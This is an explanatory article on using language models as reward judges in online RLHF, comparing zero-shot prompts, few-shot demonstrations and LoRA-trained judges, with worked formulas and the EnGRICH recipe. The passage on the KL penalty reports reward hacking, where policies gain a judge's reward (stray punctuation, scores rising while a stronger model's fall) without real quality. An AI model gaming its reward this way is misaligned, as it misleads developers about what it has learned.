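# Language models as reward judges in online RLHF: zero-shot prompts, few-shot demonstrations and LoRA adapters compared

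## What a judge does in online RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that it gives more of the answers people prefer. The model produces an answer, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that earn more. In online RLHF, the model writes these answers during training, so nobody has graded them beforehand. A training run produces far too many for people to grade as it goes, so an automatic grader has to supply the rewards.

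Developers usually train a neural network on human preferences to serve as that grader. They can instead ask an ordinary instruction-tuned language model, one that already follows written requests, how good each answer is. A model used this way is called a judge. Developers can steer a judge with written instructions alone, with instructions and worked examples, or by training a small add-on to its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output). Choosing between these three methods is harder than ranking judges on a fixed test, because a judge's grades during training keep changing the answers it has to grade.

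### Once round the loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Each step of the loop starts with a batch of prompts from a large collection. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the grader returns a score for every answer. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy answers the next batch of prompts.

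In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew on about 117,000 prompts, sampled eight answers per prompt, and had a judge grade every answer from 0 to 9. Their longest runs lasted 1,200 steps and took around 120 hours.

The judge scores the answer as a whole. A language model writes token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and in principle each token could earn its own reward. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to give every token except the last a reward of zero and attach the full score to the last one. A 200-token answer with one false sentence therefore gets a single number, and the algorithm can locate the fault only statistically, over many answers. The same paper argues that this is less of a drawback than earlier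 work supposed. It offers a theorem that whole-answer scores still give an unbiased estimate of the unknown token-level rewards, meaning one that is right on average but can still be very noisy. Whole-answer scoring is also convenient for judges, because grading a finished answer is a much more natural task than grading half a sentence.

### The objective, PPO and GRPO

The policy does not simply maximise the score. In its common form the objective is

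$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ the score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses a slight variant that multiplies the reward by $1-\beta$, with $\beta=0.05$.

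The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward from the grader without gaining the quality that the developer wanted the reward to measure. In a mild case, the summarisation policies trained by Lee and colleagues often ended their summaries with stray periods and spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed the symbols before human raters saw the text. Liu and colleagues report a more serious pattern with some of their judges, in which the training judge's scores kept rising while scores from a stronger model, which was not used to reward the policy, began to fall. The KL penalty is a common precaution, but Liu and colleagues trained without it by default because they had seen no benefit from adding it.

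Most work in this literature updates the policy with one of two algorithms. The first is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A score of 7 means little without an expected score to compare it with, so PPO trains an extra network, the value network, to predict the eventual score from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage is the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update by clipping. It compares each token's probability under the new and the old policy, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further from 1 brings no additional gain.

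Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.3. Lee's team used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that has no clipping but can subtract a value network's prediction from the score.

All of these algorithms work the same way regardless of where the reward score comes from. PSRL's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation page for a training recipe still under development, describes replacing the reward function with a separate language model, whose output PPO or GRPO can train against like any other score.

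### The usual grader, a scalar reward model

The standard source of $r(x,y)$ is a scalar reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. People are inconsistent at assigning numbers to text, so developers ask them for comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks the better one, which gives a triple $(x,y_w,y_l)$ of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects such choices to scores:

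$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores correspond to a coin flip, a lead of 1 to a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training chooses the reward model's weights $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\Delta})\big],\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

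Here $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and the average is over all the triples. The loss shrinks as $\Delta$ grows. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change it. A reward model's score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a judge's "7 out of 10" at least refers to a written scale.

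Labels are the main expense. The summarisation dataset that Lee and colleagues used has 92,000 human comparisons, and their two dialogue datasets have more than 40,000 training examples each. They estimate that a human label costs about $0.67, compared with $0.06 for a GPT-4 label at 2023 prices. At $0.67 each, the summarisation labels alone would cost roughly $62,000, excluding the cost of training annotators. The reward model also has to be held in memory during the run, alongside the policy and the reference model.

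A reward model is typically trained on answers from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the reward model's training data, and the scores become less trustworthy. Lee's team calls such a reward model "stale". The remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which takes time and money each time.

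Offline methods avoid the loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs to favour the preferred answer in each, with no separate reward model. Answers don't have to be graded during training, but the policy also gets no feedback on the answers it would now write. Developers sometimes use both offline and online methods. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline DPO stage for skills that were hard to grade with its reward model, such as reasoning and factuality, followed by online GRPO for qualities like helpfulness and conciseness.

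### Asking a language model to judge

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as

$$\mathcal{E}\leftarrow\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x\oplus C)$$

where $x$ is now the material under evaluation, $C$ is the surrounding text (instructions, criteria, perhaps examples), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever evaluation the model generates. That may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Scoring one answer by itself is pointwise judging, and saying which of two answers is better is pairwise judging. The written criteria are the rubric.

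A zero-shot judge has unchanged weights and works only from written instructions. For summaries, Lee and colleagues told the model it was an expert rater and asked for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect).

A few-shot judge also has unchanged weights, but its prompt includes worked examples of judgments, known as demonstrations. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used this method for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. The prompt listed ten proposals, each with the response and a yes or no for whether that response was desirable. The model had to infer the rule behind the labels (for example, reject anything under 30%) from these examples.

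A LoRA judge does involve training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights as they are and trains an adapter, a set of small matrices whose product is added to those weights. A bank with a few thousand customer-service replies already graded by its staff could train an adapter on those grades to get a judge that leans towards the staff's standards. A run can use LoRA for the judge, the policy, both or neither. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) applied it to the policy during PPO and cut the hardware from eight A100 processors to two.

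"Critic" also has two meanings. In PPO, the critic is the value network, which predicts scores and doesn't produce text. In work on language models as evaluators, a critic is a model that reads an answer and comments on it, and Gu and colleagues list "critics" among the names used for judges. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) uses the word in this second sense for CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that quotes passages from an answer and points out possible problems. CriticGPT was trained with PPO, so that project presumably had both kinds of critic. Using "critic" only for the value network and "judge" for the language model that grades avoids the ambiguity.

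### From AI labels to AI rewards

Language models were first used as judges in RLHF to replace human annotators, while the reward model stayed in place. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, had the assistant produce two answers to each harmful prompt, and asked a language model which answer was better according to one of the principles. They combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, which is a scalar reward model. The language model finished judging before reinforcement learning began, and the preference model supplied the reward during training. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

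Kwon and colleagues used a language model during training as a "proxy reward function". Their prompt to GPT-3 combined a task description, the user's examples or stated objective, a text record of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converted the reply into a reward of 0 or 1. The agents were small programs that played matrix games or negotiated over items, rather than chat models. To save on queries, the researchers collected GPT-3's judgments for the two simpler games in advance and reused them as rewards, rather than querying it during training.

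Lee and colleagues at Google applied the idea to text generation and tested both arrangements. They used RLAIF with a reward model and introduced direct RLAIF, in which an off-the-shelf model scores each of the policy's answers during training, without a reward model. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with direct RLAIF to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from labels by a judge of the same size.

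The name RLAIF has since been used both for training a reward model on AI labels and for optimising the policy directly on the AI's output. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes only the first, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, includes both. In the review's notation, an AI's probability of preferring one answer, $\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{AI}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$, replaces a human's, $\mathbb{P}_{\mathrm{human}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$. It then matters how closely the two agree and what the policy learns where they differ. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), reinforcement learning for instruction-following tasks that no program can check increasingly takes its rewards from judges with a rubric for each prompt.

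### What "frozen" and "plug-and-play" claim

A frozen judge keeps the same weights throughout training. Using a frozen zero-shot or few-shot judge is meant to let a developer start the loop with an existing model, without collecting preference data or training a reward model. "Plug-and-play" also means that the judge's criteria are written as text. A developer who decides that summaries should always mention dates can add a line to the rubric, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons that reflect the preference. In 2022, Bai and colleagues said one of their motives was to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels.

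Both claims are about the effort of setting up a run, and they seem right about that, though some of the effort moves to other tasks, such as wording the prompt. Kwon and colleagues tuned their zero-shot prompt on one game until it gave accurate verdicts, and only then reused its structure on the others. Some computation also moves into the training run, because the judge has to process every answer the policy writes. Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before they score, and set aside as many machines to host them as to train the policy.

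Lee and colleagues argue that direct scoring solves the problem of staleness. It does remove one cause, because an off-the-shelf judge was never trained on the early policy's answers, so the policy can't drift away from them as training data. But a judge that never changes can still grade unfamiliar text badly, and throughout the run, training can push the policy toward the kinds of text that the judge overrates.

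The LoRA judge only partly fits the slogans. Its original weights stay frozen, but the adapter must be trained on labelled judgments, and changing the criteria may require more labels and further training. It is still somewhat plug-and-play, because adapters are small and a developer can swap one for another on the same underlying model.

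## How the three kinds of judge are built

Every judge that generates its verdict as text starts from a prompt, so few-shot judges and most LoRA judges reuse the parts of a zero-shot prompt.

### Inside a zero-shot prompt

A developer who wants to score answers to customer questions might write:

```
You are an experienced reviewer of customer-support answers.
Score the answer below from 1 to 10.

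The criteria, in order of importance, are accuracy (every factual statement is correct), completeness (the answer covers everything the customer asked) and brevity (the answer has no filler). If two criteria conflict, the more important one takes priority.

10 = accurate, complete and brief
 6 = accurate, but leaves out part of what the customer asked
 2 = contains an error that would mislead the customer

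Reply only with JSON:
{"rationale": "<one or two sentences>", "score": <1 to 10>}

[Question] {question}
[Answer] {answer}
```

For each call, a program fills in the question and answer and runs the model at temperature 0, which removes randomness from its output.

The opening line of the prompt assigns the judge a role. A reviewer of support answers and a literary editor would grade the same paragraph differently, so the role helps indicate which standard to apply. It is probably the easiest part of the prompt to drop, because the criteria state the standard directly.

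*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a vague judging prompt, which asks only which of two answers is better, with one that lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, with a short question for each. Without named criteria, the model applies whatever standard it learned in training, and the developer can infer that standard only from the scores. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) found that task-specific criteria raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by three percentage points.

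Ranking the criteria settles conflicts between them. Suppose one answer is correct but omits the refund deadline, while another includes the deadline but gets it wrong. With an unranked list, the judge could prefer either answer. If it resolves such cases inconsistently, the policy receives different rewards for the same behaviour.

The score range needs descriptions as well as endpoints, because models use the same range very differently. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had judges score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used most of the range, while Alibaba's Qwen3 judges, especially the largest, put most of their scores close to 10. A policy learns little from eight answers that all score 9 or 10. Two alternative prompts for the GPT-OSS judges changed the overall level of the scores but had little effect on the order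 of the solutions, with rank correlations above 0.9 (1 would mean an identical order). Those rankings used the average of 64 calls per solution, so a single call would presumably give a less stable order.

JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read, addresses a problem that Gu and colleagues describe. A judge asked for a number may reply "low relevance", which leaves the program with no score to pass on. Some replies will be unreadable even with a required format, so the developer has to decide beforehand whether to retry, discard the answer or assign a default reward.

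Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. If a judge has a 55% chance of writing 7 and a 45% chance of writing 8 at temperature 1, two identical answers can get different rewards by chance, whereas at temperature 0 both get a 7.

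*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions, ran its judge at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. It also stored every verdict on disk, so that the same input would earn the same reward later in the run or after a restart. Storage helps because tiny numerical differences on parallel hardware can change a close verdict even at temperature 0. These steps don't make the judge more accurate, so one that overrates confident-sounding answers will now overrate them consistently. The reward also loses the 45% inclination towards 8, which averaging many calls would recover using many times the compute.

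### Why the rationale's position matters

The example prompt asks for the rationale before the score. A language model writes from left to right and predicts each token from the prompt and the text it has already written. With $x$ for everything the judge reads, $z$ for the rationale and $s$ for the score, the two orders are

$$\text{rationale first:}\quad P(z,s\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,z)$$

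$$\text{score first:}\quad P(s,z\mid x)=P(s\mid x)\,P(z\mid x,s)$$

In the first line, the score depends on $z$, so a judge that writes "the refund date is wrong" will probably then write a lower number. In the second line, the score's probability, $P(s\mid x)$, does not depend on $z$. If the judge writes a 9 and its explanation then mentions the wrong date, the score is still 9. The request for an explanation can affect the score in either order, because the request is part of $x$.

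*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) measured the effect of order on 25 sets of dialogues with known problems, such as repetition and contradictions. GPT-4's scores averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment shows that order can change scores substantially, but not which order is better. Since every set contained faults, the lower average could well be more accurate.

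*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, concludes that explanations usually bring verdicts closer to human ones. But in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), where a 32-billion-parameter model rated generated text from 0 to 2, scores agreed better with human annotators when the model wrote them before the explanation rather than after. Since the researchers needed only the scores, they could stop the judge after about 10 tokens instead of 150. Perhaps a three-point scale requires less reasoning. Testing both orders on a few hundred labelled answers before starting a run seems safer than relying on either result.

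Explanations also help people find mistakes in the rubric, and for that purpose they can come last. The recommended prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* uses JSON with an analysis of each answer before the scores and a reasoning field after the winner. Only the analysis can influence the scores. The order of the fields probably matters less for a reasoning model, which does much of its thinking in writing before it produces the JSON.

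### Adding demonstrations

A demonstration for the customer-support judge would contain a question, an answer and the JSON verdict that the developer considers correct. The model reads the examples again on every call and continues the pattern.

Examples work well for showing how strict the scale is. The description "6 = accurate, but leaves out part of what the customer asked" doesn't specify how much an answer can leave out before it drops to 4, but an example of an answer marked 4 helps to show this. Examples can also mark the boundary between two labels. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a helper model to check whether a written critique covers a given point, and the helper's prompt includes a few worked examples. In two of them, the point is that response B's multiplication is wrong. A critique that only calls response B less detailed is labelled "missing", while one that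 calls the calculation correct is labelled "incorrect". Because the point is the same in both, the examples show how ignoring an error differs from denying it.

Gu and colleagues recommend high-quality examples. A developer can find them by running the zero-shot judge on a few hundred answers that people have already scored and looking at the disagreements. A recurring mistake makes a good demonstration, but a one-off disagreement may only reflect a careless annotator. The developer should keep the chosen examples out of the set used to test the finished judge, or the test will overstate its accuracy.

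The examples also need to be varied and balanced. If every high-scoring example is long, the judge may favour long answers. If seven out of eight examples score above 7, it may default to high scores. For a pairwise judge, the better answer should come first in about half the examples. The order of the examples can matter too, since a model may lean towards the last verdict it has read. Shuffling the examples and scoring the same answers again is an easy way to check how much the order affects the scores.

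Some developers search a labelled collection for cases similar to each question and use those as the demonstrations. This makes the demonstrations more relevant, but the judge's standard can shift slightly from question to question. Answers to the same question should at least be judged with the same demonstrations, because GRPO compares those answers directly.

Demonstrations cannot supply knowledge or ability that the model lacks. Eight marked proofs won't enable a judge to find an error in a ninth if it can't follow the mathematics. Demonstrations also leave gaps between the cases they cover. If the examples in Kwon and colleagues' Ultimatum Game prompt showed a user rejecting an offer of 25% and accepting one of 35%, the user's cutoff could be anywhere in between. A written rule such as "reject anything under 30%" specifies the cutoff, which is a good reason to keep the instructions when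 adding examples.

#### The cost in context, and prefix caching

If each demonstration takes 500 tokens, eight of them add 4,000 tokens to every call. A loop that scores 1,024 answers per step would process about 4.1 million extra tokens per step, or 4.9 billion over 1,200 steps.

Prefix caching avoids most of that repeated work. A language model computes numbers called keys and values for each token it reads, and uses them when it processes later tokens. In models of this type, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if thousands of calls begin with identical text, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them.

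The saving from a shared prefix depends on the layout of the prompt. Instructions and demonstrations must come first, in the same order every time, followed by the question and then the answer, so that several answers to one question share a longer prefix. If different examples are retrieved for each question, the prompts share only the text before the first difference.

Cached demonstrations still take up memory. Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, has 28 layers with 4 key-value heads each, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, which comes to 28,672 numbers per token across the model. At two bytes per number, 4,000 tokens need about 230 megabytes, which all the calls can share. The model also attends to those tokens whenever it processes a new one, so cached examples still add computation to every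 call.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

A transformer, the standard design for language models, consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA adds a correction to each original matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times n},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Their product has the same shape as $W$ but rank at most $r$, so it can change the matrix's output in at most $r$ independent directions. The developer chooses $r$, commonly between 8 and 128. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

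The factor $\alpha/r$ sets the strength of the correction, and the developer also chooses $\alpha$. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) set $\alpha$ to twice the rank in every layer, so that different ranks could be compared at the same strength. *DecomposeRL* and Li, Wang and colleagues also use a ratio of 2.

A full update to $W$ would have $mn$ trainable numbers, while the adapter has $(m+n)r$. For rank 16 on Qwen2.5-7B, whose internal width is 3,584, the count for one layer is:

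| Matrix | Input width | Output width | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention query | 3,584 | 3,584 | 114,688 |
| Attention key | 3,584 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Attention value | 3,584 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Attention output | 3,584 | 3,584 | 114,688 |
| MLP gate | 3,584 | 18,944 | 360,448 |
| MLP up | 3,584 | 18,944 | 360,448 |
| MLP down | 18,944 | 3,584 | 360,448 |
| **One layer** | | | **1,441,792** |

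The attention matrices move information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices then process each token separately. Across 28 layers, the adapter has 40,370,176 trainable parameters, about 0.53% of the model's 7.6 billion. The same calculation gives the 36.9 million that *When Gradient Importance Lies* reports for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B at rank 32. In 16-bit precision, the 7B adapter takes up about 81 megabytes and the model roughly 15 gigabytes.

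Three quarters of those parameters belong to the MLP matrices. The original LoRA method adapted only the attention query and value matrices, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapting every weight matrix works better, and that attention-only adapters do worse even when a higher rank gives them the same number of parameters. The memory saved by leaving out the MLP matrices therefore doesn't seem worth the loss in performance.

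Most of the saving comes during training. Li, Zhang and Giannakis give a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of processor memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, which would put Qwen2.5-7B at about 122 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen model takes 15 gigabytes, and only the 40 million new parameters need the training records that make full fine-tuning use so much memory. Both methods need additional memory for the text being processed.

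After training, a developer can permanently add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, so the judge runs no slower than the original model. Keeping the adapter separate instead lets several judges share one copy of the frozen weights. Neither arrangement needs the 4,000 tokens of examples.

### What the adapter learns to produce

The formula places no restriction on what the judge learns. That depends on the training target, and the common choices give quite different judges.

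#### A single number

A developer can replace the part of the model that predicts the next token with a scalar head, a small layer that outputs one number. For Qwen2.5-7B, this head has 3,584 weights. The developer then trains the adapter and the head together on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result is a scalar reward model trained with fewer resources than usual.

*Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) built one to score how hard a question about a passage was. It used LLaMA-2-7B-chat with rank-16 adapters on every linear layer, and training fitted on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The researchers also experimented with a margin in the loss. A common version is

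$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\Delta-m)}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the preferred item's score minus the other's, and $m$ is larger when annotators saw a clearer difference. The model then has to separate very different items by more than nearly equal ones.

A scalar head is fast, because it needs to read the answer once and writes nothing. It gives no explanation, however.

#### A written verdict

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the text output and trains the judge to imitate good judgments. If $X$ contains the instructions and answers, and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the target judgment, training minimises

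$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})$$

which is the average surprise of the model $\pi$ at each target token, given the tokens before it.

This loss counts every token equally. In a judgment with a 150-token rationale and a one-token verdict, the verdict contributes less than 1% of the total. A judge can therefore reduce the loss a good deal by learning how annotators phrase their comments, without getting much better at picking winners. That might help explain why fine-tuning on human critiques slightly reduced the overall accuracy of one of the two models in the EnGRICH experiments.

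*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) uses iterative rejection sampling instead. The judge writes judgments on labelled examples, the developer keeps those that reach the correct verdict, and the judge trains on them before the cycle repeats. The judge learns from text much like its own, so it doesn't have to imitate a stronger model's style. Because the filter checks only the verdict, it can also keep judgments that reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning.

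#### A correct verdict, by reinforcement learning

Here the judge is itself trained by reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers with a known preference, it writes several judgments, and each judgment receives a reward. In the simplest version tested by Li, Wang and colleagues, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable reply. GRPO then makes the judgments with higher rewards more likely. The judge doesn't have to imitate human rationales, so it can develop its own way of reasoning.

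Reinforcement learning may need only very small adapters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Thinking Machines Lab also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at low ranks, as it had expected from information theory. The same argument seems to apply to pairwise judging, where a right-or-wrong result provides at most one bit of information per judgment. However, judging creative writing is very different from solving school mathematics problems, so these results don't establish that a tiny adapter would be enough.

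Another difficulty with binary verdicts is that a judge that guesses will be right half the time, and each lucky guess reinforces the reasoning that came with it. This happens much less often with mathematics problems that have thousands of possible answers.

### EnGRICH, a recipe from October 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent designed EnGRICH to reward good reasons as well as correct choices. The judge, which they call a generative reward model, reads a conversation and two answers, writes a short critique of both, and then chooses A or B. Because the critique comes first, it can influence the choice.

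The researchers built separate LoRA judges on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. Both adapters use rank 128 with $\alpha=256$ on all seven matrices in each layer. The Qwen3-4B adapter has 264 million trainable parameters, between 6% and 7% of the model.

The training data contain 60,000 preference pairs. For 12,000 of them, people also wrote down why they preferred one answer. The other 48,000 have only the preference. Within each source of preference-only data, the researchers put the better answer on side A half the time.

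Two helper models turn the human critiques into a reward. A rubric generator reads a pair of responses and writes one to five points that a good critique should mention, such as a specific miscalculation in response B. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. The paper calls the two helpers together "MetaCritic", which is unrelated to PPO's critic. Each helper has its own rank-64 adapter on the same kind of frozen model as the judge.

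Both helpers, the rubric generator and the verifier, begin with supervised fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracts the main points from the human critiques, and the rubric generator learns to write such points from the conversation and the two answers alone. The verifier learns to reproduce Qwen3.7-Max's labels. The judge's training therefore relies on human critiques that another language model has already processed.

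If a critique has $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, its quality score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, $q=4/7$, or about 0.57. If the critique had left out the incorrect point, $q$ would be $4/6$, or about 0.67, so a false statement lowers $q$ more than an omission does.

The reward for a judgment is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{unreadable format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong choice}\\ 1+0.5\,q & \text{correct choice}\end{cases}$$

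With the critique in the example, the judge would receive a reward of about 1.29 for the correct choice and 0 for the wrong one. A correct choice always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one, and the quality of the critique affects the reward only when the choice is correct. If good critiques were rewarded regardless of the choice, the judge could gain reward by writing plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

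The judge writes eight judgments per pair, and GRPO compares them. When all eight are readable but wrong, they all earn 0 and the comparison provides no training signal. EnGRICH then picks one at random and has the judge revise it using the rubric and the verifier's labels. The revision prompt doesn't include the correct choice. If the revision chooses correctly, it replaces the original and earns a positive reward. The update treats the revision as a response to the original prompt, without the hints, because the judge won't have them after training.

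A revision can also succeed simply because the judge switched its choice. The researchers acknowledge that a successful revision guarantees a readable reply and the correct preference, but not that the reasons have improved.

The rubric generator is still trained alongside the judge. It writes several rubrics for each pair and gets a higher reward for those that rank the judge's critiques in the right order. On every pair, critiques with correct choices should rank above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human comments, the researchers also use points from those comments to rank critiques whose choices were equally correct. In this way they try to extend what the helpers learned from these pairs to the other 48,000. The verifier stays fixed so that a critique always gets the same labels for a given rubric.

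Training took one pass through the data on 32 H20 processors, with 937 updates for Qwen3-4B. The developer can then discard the rubric generator and verifier and run the judge alone. EnGRICH did better than the other training methods in the study on all seven test sets. Its reward still depends on the rubric generator and verifier's standard for a good critique, so training the judge raises, on a smaller scale, the same problem as training a policy against the judge.

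### Labels, upkeep and a change of criteria

A zero-shot judge needs labels only for testing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* advises checking any judge against human labels on a representative sample. A few-shot judge needs a handful more labels for its demonstrations, which deserve particular care because every score depends on them. EnGRICH used 60,000 preference pairs from existing collections. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, collecting that many would cost a developer about $40,000, not including any written critiques.

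Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that strong reasoning models judge unfamiliar answers well without extra training, but cost much more to run than trained reward models.

Suppose the company behind the customer-support judge decides that brevity now matters more than completeness. With a zero-shot judge, the developer swaps two lines in the prompt, rewrites the description of a score of 6 and tests the new version on answers scored under the new policy. Verdicts stored under the old prompt are now out of date. *DecomposeRL* files each verdict under a code computed from the full prompt and settings, so a changed prompt never retrieves an old score.

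With a few-shot judge, the developer also has to review the demonstrations. An example that gives a long, thorough answer a 9 would now contradict the instructions, and the developer can't easily predict which the judge would follow. Rescoring eight examples might take an hour. The server must also recompute the cached prefix, which is trivial.

A LoRA judge may have learned its criteria from labels alone, without the criteria ever appearing in its prompt. EnGRICH's judging prompt includes instructions to evaluate impartially and analyse strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't mention brevity or completeness, so there is no line to swap to change how the judge weighs them. The developer could add an instruction about brevity, but it might have little effect because the adapter was trained to favour whatever the old annotators preferred. A dependable change would mean finding the pairs where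 the new policy reverses the preference, relabelling them and training again. Training on many different rubrics, with labels that follow whichever rubric is in the prompt, should make a LoRA judge easier to redirect, but it requires more varied labels at the start.

Replacing the underlying model also takes more work with an adapter than with a prompt. A developer can give an existing prompt and its demonstrations to a newer model the same day, although the scores may be higher or lower overall and need checking. An adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$ are corrections to one particular set of weights. A newer model has different weights and often different dimensions, so the developer has to keep the training data and train a new adapter.

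## How a verdict becomes a reward, and what theory says makes it useful

A training algorithm needs one number per answer, so a small program converts the judge's written reply into a number. A policy can learn quickly or hardly at all from the same judge, depending on how the program does this conversion.

### Reading a stated score

The simplest program copies the number. With the customer-support judge, it reads the JSON reply and uses the score field as the reward. Some judges return several sub-scores instead, and the program adds them up with weights. The one study that trained policies against all three kinds of judge gave correctness a weight of 0.35, safety 0.25, reasoning 0.20, facts 0.15 and clarity 0.05. Take an answer that is wrong and misstates its facts, but is harmless and easy to read, with a little sound reasoning along the way. With sub-scores of 0, 1, 0.2, 0 and 1 in that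 order, its reward is

$$0.35(0)+0.25(1)+0.20(0.2)+0.15(0)+0.05(1)=0.34$$

Giving a wrong answer a third of the maximum reward does little harm while the policy also writes correct answers, which would score close to 1. It matters more on questions that the policy can't yet solve. If all its answers are wrong and harmless, correctness and safety add the same amount to each, so which wrong answer the algorithm reinforces depends on the smaller sub-scores. A developer could give zero to any answer that fails on correctness, but the policy would then get no reward for partly sound reasoning.

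Pass/fail verdicts are easier to combine, but not always easier to parse. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked their judges for a 1 or a 0 in a box. One judge put its verdict between answer tags instead, so their program had to accept the last verdict in either format.

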